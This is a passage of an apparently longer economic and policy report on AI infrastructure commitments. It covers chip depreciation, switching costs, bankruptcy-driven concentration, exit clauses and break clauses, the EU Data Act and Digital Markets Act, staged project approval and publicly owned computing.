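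Delay can still cost a developer far more than an exit fee. For a 100-megawatt data centre, a one-year delay costs $543 million in the Carnegie model, while the exit fee in the earlier Ohio example is $30.6 million. A town that can delay a project therefore has bargaining power, unless a neighbouring town offers to approve the project sooner.

### What expires by itself

Some commitments weaken because the equipment wears out, without any vote or lawsuit. Kshirsagar and Chen's *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years, while large technology companies spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts. The paper cites an unnamed Google architect who estimated that chips under heavy use last one to two years, and three at most. Newer chips also make old ones uncompetitive. Nvidia's GB200 serves models four to five times as fast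 as the H100, which came out two years earlier.

But a chip that is slower than its successor can still be worth running. If an old chip costs 50 cents to run for each million tokens and customers pay $1, its owner still earns 50 cents, even if a new chip costs only 10 cents to run. The old chip is worth switching off only when the price falls below 50 cents. Computing is scarce at present, and Anthropic has agreed to lease equipment for five years in its Anthropic Direct programme, so one to three years is probably too short an estimate of a chip's useful life for now. In a slump, old chips would lose their value much sooner.

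Kshirsagar and Chen argue that depreciation accounting helps large companies win customers. If $30 billion of chips last three years, they cost $10 billion a year, but a company that spreads the cost over six years reports only $5 billion. It can cut its prices and still appear profitable during the years when customers choose their suppliers. This "capital subsidy" works only if investors accept the reported profits without adjusting them. The company spends the same cash under either method, and investors who know how long it expects the chips to last can recalculate the profits.

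#### Do customers outlast the hardware?

Kshirsagar and Chen consider three possible outcomes when the first generation of chips needs replacing.

| Does more computing still produce much better models? | Can customers switch easily? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Less important | Companies that can afford the most computing keep the best models |
| No | No | Present suppliers keep their customers, even if rivals offer something better |
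| No | Yes | Low early prices bring no lasting advantage |

In October 2025 they thought the second outcome most likely because they believed AI capabilities were levelling off. They compare it with internet search, where people could change search engine with one click but rarely did. A business that has built its procedures around an AI system faces much more work to switch. But a business that spends millions on AI also has more reason to compare suppliers than someone who uses a free search engine.

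Models have kept improving quickly since then, so the first outcome, which the paper dismissed as increasingly implausible, now deserves more weight. If it happens, ageing hardware gives small developers little freedom, because they would have to raise the money for each new generation. But fast improvement also gives customers repeated reasons to switch models.

Customers can probably switch suppliers more easily at some layers of AI infrastructure than at others. The Pentagon replaced a model across its classified systems in seven months. But customers rarely change cloud provider, so they may stay with the same cloud or data platform through several generations of chips.

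#### When AI becomes cheaper

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $13 million this year might cost $1 million next year. A customer that only needs today's capabilities should soon be able to buy them from many more suppliers. This helps a developer that wants to train the best model less, because the cost of training at the frontier has been rising.

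A fall in the price of AI does not automatically lower the cost of switching suppliers. In the first section's example, a hospital group could buy a rival AI service for $8 million a year but would have to spend $5 million on the move. Over two years, it would save money by leaving only if its current supplier charged more than $10.5 million a year. If the rival's price fell 13-fold, to about $0.6 million a year, and the move still cost $5 million, that threshold would fall to $3.1 million. The current supplier could still charge about $2.5 million a year more than the rival, the same gap as before.

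The group's maximum bill falls by about 70 per cent, a large benefit. But the supplier can still add $2.5 million a year because of the switching cost. That amount was about a quarter of the maximum price before, and it is now four fifths. The supplier's power over this customer will shrink only if AI also reduces the work of switching, as the CMA expects coding agents to do for cloud services.

### What the railways left behind

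When American railways failed after the financial panic of 1873, their owners lost money but the track remained. Kshirsagar describes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* how financiers such as J.P. Morgan reorganised bankrupt lines and combined them with others. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's railway mileage.

Farmers with only one railway line nearby faced a monopoly however low national concentration was, because one in Iowa could not send grain on a railway in Georgia. The national concentration index does not measure this. If the seven groups were equal in size, their shares would add only about 635 points to the index, far below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

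Even so, the public gained a great deal from the investors' losses. Track laid in the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s. Farmers could reach larger markets, which made it worthwhile to specialise and buy machinery. The railways charged by weight and distance, could not easily see which farms were most profitable and lacked the skills to run farms themselves. Kshirsagar adds that regulation helped to limit the railways' power, but only became effective almost two decades after the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887.

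He doubts that AI will leave as much behind. A newcomer that buys three-year-old chips from a bankrupt data centre will struggle to compete with companies that use new ones. Cloud companies can also see which customers' products are growing and launch their own versions, an advantage railways did not have over farmers.

Some of the infrastructure would survive, though. Buildings, power stations and grid connections last much longer than chips, and a site that already has electricity is valuable where a new connection takes years. A newcomer that buys such a site at a discount makes only a limited saving, because the equipment inside costs far more than the building. If it buys a $1 billion building for half price but must fill it with $3 billion of new equipment, it saves $500 million, an eighth of the full $4 billion cost.

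Kshirsagar suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might be AI's equivalent of the track. They do not wear out, and people can keep using them after their developer fails. They will help most if enough companies can offer the computing power to run them.

His account of the industry is out of date in some respects. He expects only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta to have the cash to keep replacing their chips after a crash, and describes OpenAI as dependent on Microsoft's exclusive infrastructure. OpenAI has since gained other suppliers, and Anthropic has raised more than $100 billion by selling shares. But both companies rely on fast growth to pay for what they have ordered, so a crash would test whether they are independent.

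### How a bankruptcy can concentrate the industry

Bankruptcy can free a company from a contract that it could not otherwise afford to leave. American law lets a bankrupt company reject many contracts that neither side has finished carrying out. The other party can claim damages, but it usually has to share the remaining money with other creditors.

In the earlier example of a minimum-spend contract, the supplier would demand at least $70 billion to release the developer from the contract in a slump. If the developer went bankrupt, the supplier could claim that $70 billion, but it would get only $14 billion if creditors received 20 cents on the dollar. The developer's shareholders would probably lose everything, and the supplier might then struggle to repay its own lenders.

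The contract is gone, but somebody will buy the failed company's data centres, models or customer accounts. The effect on competition depends on who buys them. The table starts with four data-centre owners of equal size and shows the concentration score after one fails.

| Who buys the failed company's data centres | Market shares afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A newcomer | Four of 25% | 2,500 |
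| The three survivors, in equal parts | Three of 33.3% | 3,333 |
| One survivor | 50%, 25% and 25% | 3,750 |

At the auction, a survivor may have cash when lenders refuse to finance a newcomer, and it also gains from keeping a competitor out. If the data centres would earn either buyer $1 billion, and keeping out a newcomer would let the survivor earn another $300 million from its existing sites, the survivor can afford to bid more.

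A competition authority could block the sale, but it may hesitate if the only alternative is to close the data centres and interrupt their customers' services. American merger policy can allow such a sale when a failing company has no other reasonable buyer. After the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, Level 3 bought the assets of several bankrupt competitors and Verizon absorbed the former WorldCom. By the middle of the decade, a handful of large carriers controlled most American broadband infrastructure.

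### Exits that nobody attempted

Exits that make the news are a poor guide to how easily customers can leave, because a customer that wants to leave but stays after seeing the likely bill usually does not announce it. If 100 customers want to leave a supplier, 80 may be unable to afford to try, while 18 of the other 20 succeed. A researcher who studies only the attempts would then find a success rate of 90 per cent, although only 18 per cent of those who wanted to leave did so.

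The Pentagon and OpenAI are the kind of customers likely to try to undo a commitment. The Pentagon can give orders to its contractors, and several cloud companies wanted OpenAI's business. Their success does not show that a small hospital or a town could do the same.

A list of famous disputes can also make leaving look harder than it is, because easy exits attract little attention. A business that switches from one AI model to another has no reason to announce it. The list therefore omits many customers who left without difficulty, as well as those who never tried.

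A researcher can partly avoid this problem by studying customers who had to move for reasons unrelated to cost, such as a government order or a supplier's closure. The Food and Drug Administration and the Pentagon are useful cases, since low cost was not the reason either left Claude. Asking customers who stayed also helps, as the CMA did in its cloud investigation.

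## What contract terms and rules would keep options open?

The Pentagon ordered its contractors to change AI supplier. A hospital cannot do that, so it should secure a way to leave before it signs a contract. The right protection depends on what would make leaving difficult. A customer that still owes ten years of payments gains little from a free data transfer, and a generous termination clause is little help if no other system can read the customer's records.

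| What makes leaving expensive | Remedy | Price of the remedy | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments still owed | Termination rights, shorter terms, break clauses | Dearer or less certain supply | In some contracts |
| Assets to write off | Approval in stages | Delay | Regulators can use it now |
| Fees for moving data | A ban on those fees | Suppliers may raise other prices | In EU law, fully from January 2027 |
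| Rebuilding the service elsewhere | Portable data and tested fallbacks | Maintaining a second system | Partly required in the EU |
| No other supplier | Public computing, supplier diversity | Public money | Mostly proposed |
| A total that nobody reviews | Disclosure, cumulative review, joint stress tests | Paperwork and delay | Partly |

### What is the right to leave worth?

Suppose a firm contract for computing costs a developer $10 billion a year for ten years. Its supplier also offers a contract that the developer can leave after year five, at a price 15 per cent higher. The firm contract costs $100 billion whatever happens. The flexible one costs $115 billion if the developer stays and $57.5 billion if it leaves. If p is the chance that it will leave, the flexible contract is cheaper on average when

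115 − 57.5p < 100, which means p > 26%

The threshold would be about 10 per cent if the flexible contract cost 5 per cent more, and 46 per cent if it cost 30 per cent more.

This assumes that the developer earns nothing from computing it no longer needs. If it could rent out the last five years of capacity for $20 billion, the threshold would rise to 40 per cent. The timing of the payments also matters, because the developer pays the higher price from the first year but saves nothing until the sixth. If it discounts future money by 10 per cent a year, the threshold is about 34 per cent even if it rents nothing out.

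A supplier will sell the exit right only if it expects to gain too. Both sides can gain when the supplier is better than the developer at finding a new tenant. If the developer could rent out the unwanted capacity for $10 billion and the supplier could get $30 billion, both do better under the flexible contract when the chance of the developer leaving is between 32 and 55 per cent. Below that range the developer does better with the firm contract, and above it the supplier does.

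The developer, however, counts only its own savings. If it thinks its chance of leaving is 15 per cent, the flexible contract costs it $6.4 billion more on average, so it signs the firm one. But a government that might later want to halt training would also benefit if the developer could stop paying. If the exit right is worth more than $6.4 billion to the public, someone other than the developer will have to require it or help pay for it.

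### Shorter terms and break clauses

A shorter contract limits what a customer can owe, but usually at a higher price. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that cloud providers sometimes give discounts to customers who commit for two or three years.

A customer can also split its purchases among contracts that end in different years. For example, it could buy $10 billion of computing a year through five five-year contracts, each worth $2 billion a year, with one ending every year. It could then drop a fifth of its capacity each year without a penalty, but it could never leave all at once without one. Contracts that all end on the same date are better for a group whose members are afraid to leave alone. If the contracts of a developer, its cloud company and its utility all end in the same year, each can reconsider without risking a penalty.

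A break clause lets a party suspend or end a contract if a particular event occurs. Such a clause might reduce a developer's minimum payments if a government ordered it to stop training, or if an outside evaluator found that a model had crossed an agreed danger threshold. Anthropic's reported ways out of its three big cloud contracts depend on the supplier failing to meet its obligations, so Anthropic would probably still owe most of the money if a law limited training.

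The developer should not control the trigger, because it might declare a safety emergency whenever demand fell. Lenders would probably oppose even an independent trigger, because the clause would move some of the loss from the developer to its supplier, and so to them.

As a compromise, a contract might reduce the payments during a halt without cancelling them. The developer could pay $4 billion a year instead of $10 billion, if that covered the supplier's loan repayments. The supplier could also stop delivering new machines, which would avoid a sudden jump in training when the halt ended. No government has yet ordered such a halt, so nobody knows how well these clauses would work.

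### Approving a project in stages

A regulator can limit what a project puts at risk by approving one part and deciding on the rest later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that chips, the most expensive part of a data centre, usually arrive at the end of construction. A regulator could therefore review the project before the owner commits to buying them, while most of the money is still unspent.

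Delay is the main cost. In one model, a 100-megawatt American data centre brings in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A six-month delay costs it $353 million, about 3.5 per cent of its lifetime value. Developers that borrow may suffer most, because interest accumulates while they wait and their lenders may renegotiate or withdraw. A regulator can avoid much of this cost by setting decision dates in advance and reviewing the second stage while builders work on the first.

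A government can also offer faster reviews in return for better exit terms. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest fast-track reviews for projects that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments. The government could also require a deposit against stranded costs. If the fast track saved six months, the developer could accept conditions costing up to $353 million and still be better off.

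Approving a project in stages keeps options open only if the regulator can, in practice, refuse the next stage. Louisiana may find it hard to refuse Meta's seven additional gas plants.

### Europe's right to switch

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of most cloud services and online software a right to leave. This right overrides the agreed length of the contract and covers contracts signed before the Act applied, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI* reproduces the rules, which work as follows:

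1. The customer gives notice, which the provider cannot require to be longer than two months.
2. The provider helps the customer move within 30 days and keeps the service running. If it can show that this is technically impossible, it may take up to seven months.
3. The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data before the provider erases it.

The customer may extend the transition period once. The provider must also support the customer's exit plan, publish its data formats and identify any services that are especially difficult or expensive to leave.

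Providers may currently charge no more than the direct cost of a switch, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing for it. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that customers can still have to pay ordinary service fees, their own internal moving costs and charges for transferring data between clouds they use at the same time. A similar law would save the public body in the earlier example the £10,000 it had to pay to move its data, but not the £120,000 it had to pay to rewrite its software.

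Penalties for leaving early could matter much more. The Act allows fixed-term contracts with "proportionate" penalties but does not define "proportionate". Suppose a customer signs for three years at €1 million a year and leaves after one. If the provider can demand the other €2 million, the customer saves nothing by leaving. If the provider can reclaim only the €200,000 discount it gave for the longer term, the customer saves €1.8 million. A legal commentary on Mondaq reports that some large vendors insist that customers who switch keep paying for their subscriptions.

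The Act may not cover the largest AI contracts. Under the Dutch regulator's draft guidance, it covers a service only if the service draws on a shared pool of computing that customers can quickly scale up or down (Rijo 2026, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*). A data centre that serves a single developer might not qualify, and the Act exempts many custom-built services from some of its rules. The right to switch is therefore likely to help a customer such as a hospital more than a frontier developer.

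### What have regulators enforced?

By August 2026, only six of 21 EU countries surveyed had appointed authorities to enforce the Act, according to Cullen International's *Competent authorities for EU data rules* (2026). Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), took on the task at the end of May.

German fines are small for companies of this size. The law firm Härting lists a maximum of €100,000 for obstructing a switch and €50,000 for leaving the required terms out of a contract. In the example above, a provider that kept €2 million by obstructing the switch could pay the larger fine and still profit. The regulator can also issue an order and impose penalty payments of up to €500,000, but it must first give the company time to correct the problem. The German regulator has said it will begin with advice, and the Dutch regulator, ACM, is also starting by talking to cloud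 companies.

The Act has nevertheless affected prices. TechRepublic's *Google Cloud Launches Free Multicloud Transfers Amid EU Data Act* reports that Google made transfers between clouds free for European customers, while Microsoft began charging them at cost. Amazon offered reduced rates on request. These changes are useful, but the British evidence suggests that transfer fees were never the main barrier for most customers.

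A second European law, the Digital Markets Act, carries a much bigger threat, with fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Act, the first cloud services to fall under it. According to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026), the two companies have six months to comply with rules on moving data and switching software. The Commission is still investigating whether the Act suits cloud services, so its practical effect is uncertain.

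European lawmakers may weaken the Data Act. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) explains that the Commission wants to exempt older contracts from most of the switching rules if they are for custom-made services or with smaller providers. The ban on switching charges would still apply to these contracts. A June draft from the Council, which represents national governments, would also explicitly allow proportionate termination penalties. Draft opinions for two parliamentary committees would delete the exemptions, partly because a provider could relabel an ordinary service as "custom-made" to avoid the rules.

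The Council of the EU (2026) announced its agreed position on the wider package in *Digital rulebook* on 21 October. Parliament's talks have paused at least once because its largest group was split, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

Some investors object to the right itself. The venture capital firm Point Nine argues in *The Right to Switch under the EU Data Act* that customers should always be able to take their data, but should honour long contracts that professionals have negotiated as equals. This argument is fair when a customer accepted a discount and later changed its mind, but weaker when the customer had only two or three suppliers to choose from, all with similar terms.

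### Being allowed to leave and being able to

ACM's *Data Act Cloud* (2026) surveyed 420 business users of cloud services. Of the 172 who had tried to switch provider, 52 had failed. Among those who succeeded, about three in five found it easy to take their data, but half said the move had slowed or disrupted their work. About 40 per cent had to pay the provider they left.

The survey took place before the Act applied, so it cannot measure the Act's effects. Nearly half the respondents worked for firms with fewer than ten employees, whose systems are probably simpler than a ministry's. But the answers suggest that moving data is easier than moving the work that depends on it. And 44 per cent of respondents had never heard of the Act, so many customers may not use their new rights.

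A customer needs a fallback system that its staff have tested, because the right to leave and portable data don't guarantee a working replacement. The Pentagon, for instance, had contracts with other AI developers but still needed months to replace Claude.

Suppose a failed AI platform costs a health service €2 million a day, and restoring normal service takes 20 days with an untested fallback. Regular tests would cut that to three days and save €34 million per failure. If the tests and spare capacity cost €1.7 million a year, they are worthwhile when the annual chance of a failure is above 5 per cent. A tested fallback also gives the customer more bargaining power, because the supplier knows the customer can leave.

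This readiness requires staff to maintain two sets of software, permissions and procedures. Small organisations could share a fallback if they do not all need it at once. Standard contracts can reduce the legal work but not the technical work. The European Commission offers optional cloud clauses in its *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*.

### Who could review the total?

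A hospital can test whether it could leave its provider, but it cannot see whether every other hospital plans to use the same backup. No one can judge the combined effect of many commitments without knowing what they are.

Some disclosure already exists. Anthropic listed its commitments in filings, and the Data Act requires cloud providers to identify the services that are hardest to leave, although Härting's list of German fines does not include one for breaking this duty.

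A register of large AI contracts would go further. To be useful, it would have to include minimum payments, end dates and exit terms as well as headline values. Companies would object that rivals could learn their prices, but a regulator could keep individual contracts confidential and publish only the totals.

A test of AI commitments could judge those totals by copying the review of cumulative effects in environmental law. EU rules require developers of many large projects to consider each project's effects together with those of other existing or approved projects. American agencies long had to consider cumulative effects too, but the United States is cutting back this kind of review. The White House withdrew the governing regulations in 2025, and data centres and power plants have also received the exemptions that Chen describes.

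In a hypothetical region with 10,000 megawatts of generating capacity, regulators closely examine any project that would use more than 5 per cent of it. Five data centres of 400 megawatts each would avoid this scrutiny because each would use only 4 per cent, even though together they would use 20 per cent. If regulators instead set a combined limit of 10 per cent, they would pause to review the third project, which would bring the total to 12 per cent.

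However, a cumulative limit can itself make developers rush to apply, because the third developer may be refused even though its project is identical to the first applicant's. The regulator could reduce this pressure by considering applications in batches or auctioning the remaining capacity. Reviewing the concentration of power in the AI industry would be harder, because officials would have to estimate how many workable alternatives customers had left, and they have no unit for this as simple as the megawatt is for electricity.

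Regulators could use stress tests to examine what would happen if an AI supplier failed, much as central banks already use them to check whether banks could survive a severe recession. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to prepare and test plans for leaving their most important technology suppliers. A joint test for AI would check whether such plans could all work at the same time. If three agencies each need 100 units of computing in an emergency and all rely on a backup supplier with 150 units to spare, each plan would work alone, but only one agency could move in full. No regulator yet runs such a test across AI developers, cloud companies and the public services that use them.

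### When the government buys the computers

Even a good review cannot help if there is no alternative supplier. A government could create one by building its own data centres or reserving part of its spending for smaller companies.

The first approach can be slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that no construction had begun on the EU's AI Gigafactories by June 2026, more than a year after the EU announced the programme. They advise governments to concentrate on removing delays rather than spend scarce public money subsidising a lucrative industry. Chen would rather redirect the state's power over AI towards the interests of workers and the public. These positions are partly compatible, since a government could refuse to subsidise commercial data centres but still pay for computing that its hospitals and researchers need.

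A public data centre can itself become a commitment. It needs new chips every few years, its staff and host town will want it to stay open, and its software may work with only one company's chips. If it performs badly, ministers may keep paying for it rather than admit that they wasted the first investment. Parliament could set an end date and require a new vote to keep the centre open beyond it. The government could also rent capacity from several suppliers before deciding to build. To have a fallback without leaving the machines idle, it could let researchers use them on the condition that public services get priority in an emergency.

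Rules on supplier diversity can leave buyers with fewer suppliers. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four tiers of requirements for sensitive government work. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that American companies could not legally meet its standards because the CLOUD Act, a US law, can require them to hand over data stored abroad. Such a rule would protect European agencies from American demands for data. But an agency that could previously choose among three American suppliers and two European ones would be left with the two European ones, and either might charge more.

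### Would flexibility favour the richest companies?

Firm commitments also create options, because some power stations and data centres would not be built or reopened without them. Constellation, for instance, decided to restart its reactor at Three Mile Island only after Microsoft promised to buy the electricity. Lenders to data centres need similar reassurance. Chen notes that a data centre's value depends on its tenants' income, and that the resale value of the chips that secure many of the loans fluctuates.

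A law that let every customer leave a contract early without paying could leave customers with fewer suppliers to switch to, because newcomers could borrow less to build. Suppose a newcomer wants to build a data centre for $5 billion. A customer will pay it $1 billion a year after running costs, and lenders will advance 60 per cent of the rent that the contract guarantees. A firm ten-year contract would support a loan of $6 billion, enough to build. If the customer could leave after five years at no cost, lenders would offer only $3 billion. The newcomer would have to find the other $2 billion, which a large cloud company could pay from its profits.

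This is a serious objection to free exits, but a contract can protect lenders without requiring the customer to make every remaining payment. If the newcomer borrowed the full $5 billion and repaid it evenly over ten years, it would still owe $2.5 billion after year five, ignoring interest. An exit fee of $2.5 billion would repay the lenders and still save the customer half of the $5 billion it would have owed under the firm contract. The newcomer would lose some expected profit and probably charge more at the start, but it could still borrow the money to build.

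The contract could also let the customer transfer it to another company. The lenders would keep receiving rent, though they would need to be satisfied that the new tenant could pay it. Like resale, this would work better when computing was scarce than in a slump.

Regulators can also apply the strictest rules only to the suppliers that depend least on outside lenders. The Digital Markets Act designations partly do this, since they cover Amazon and Microsoft but not smaller cloud companies. The proposed exemption for smaller providers' older contracts follows similar reasoning. It would help newcomers compete with the largest companies, but it could also let them lock in their customers, who would have weaker rights to leave.
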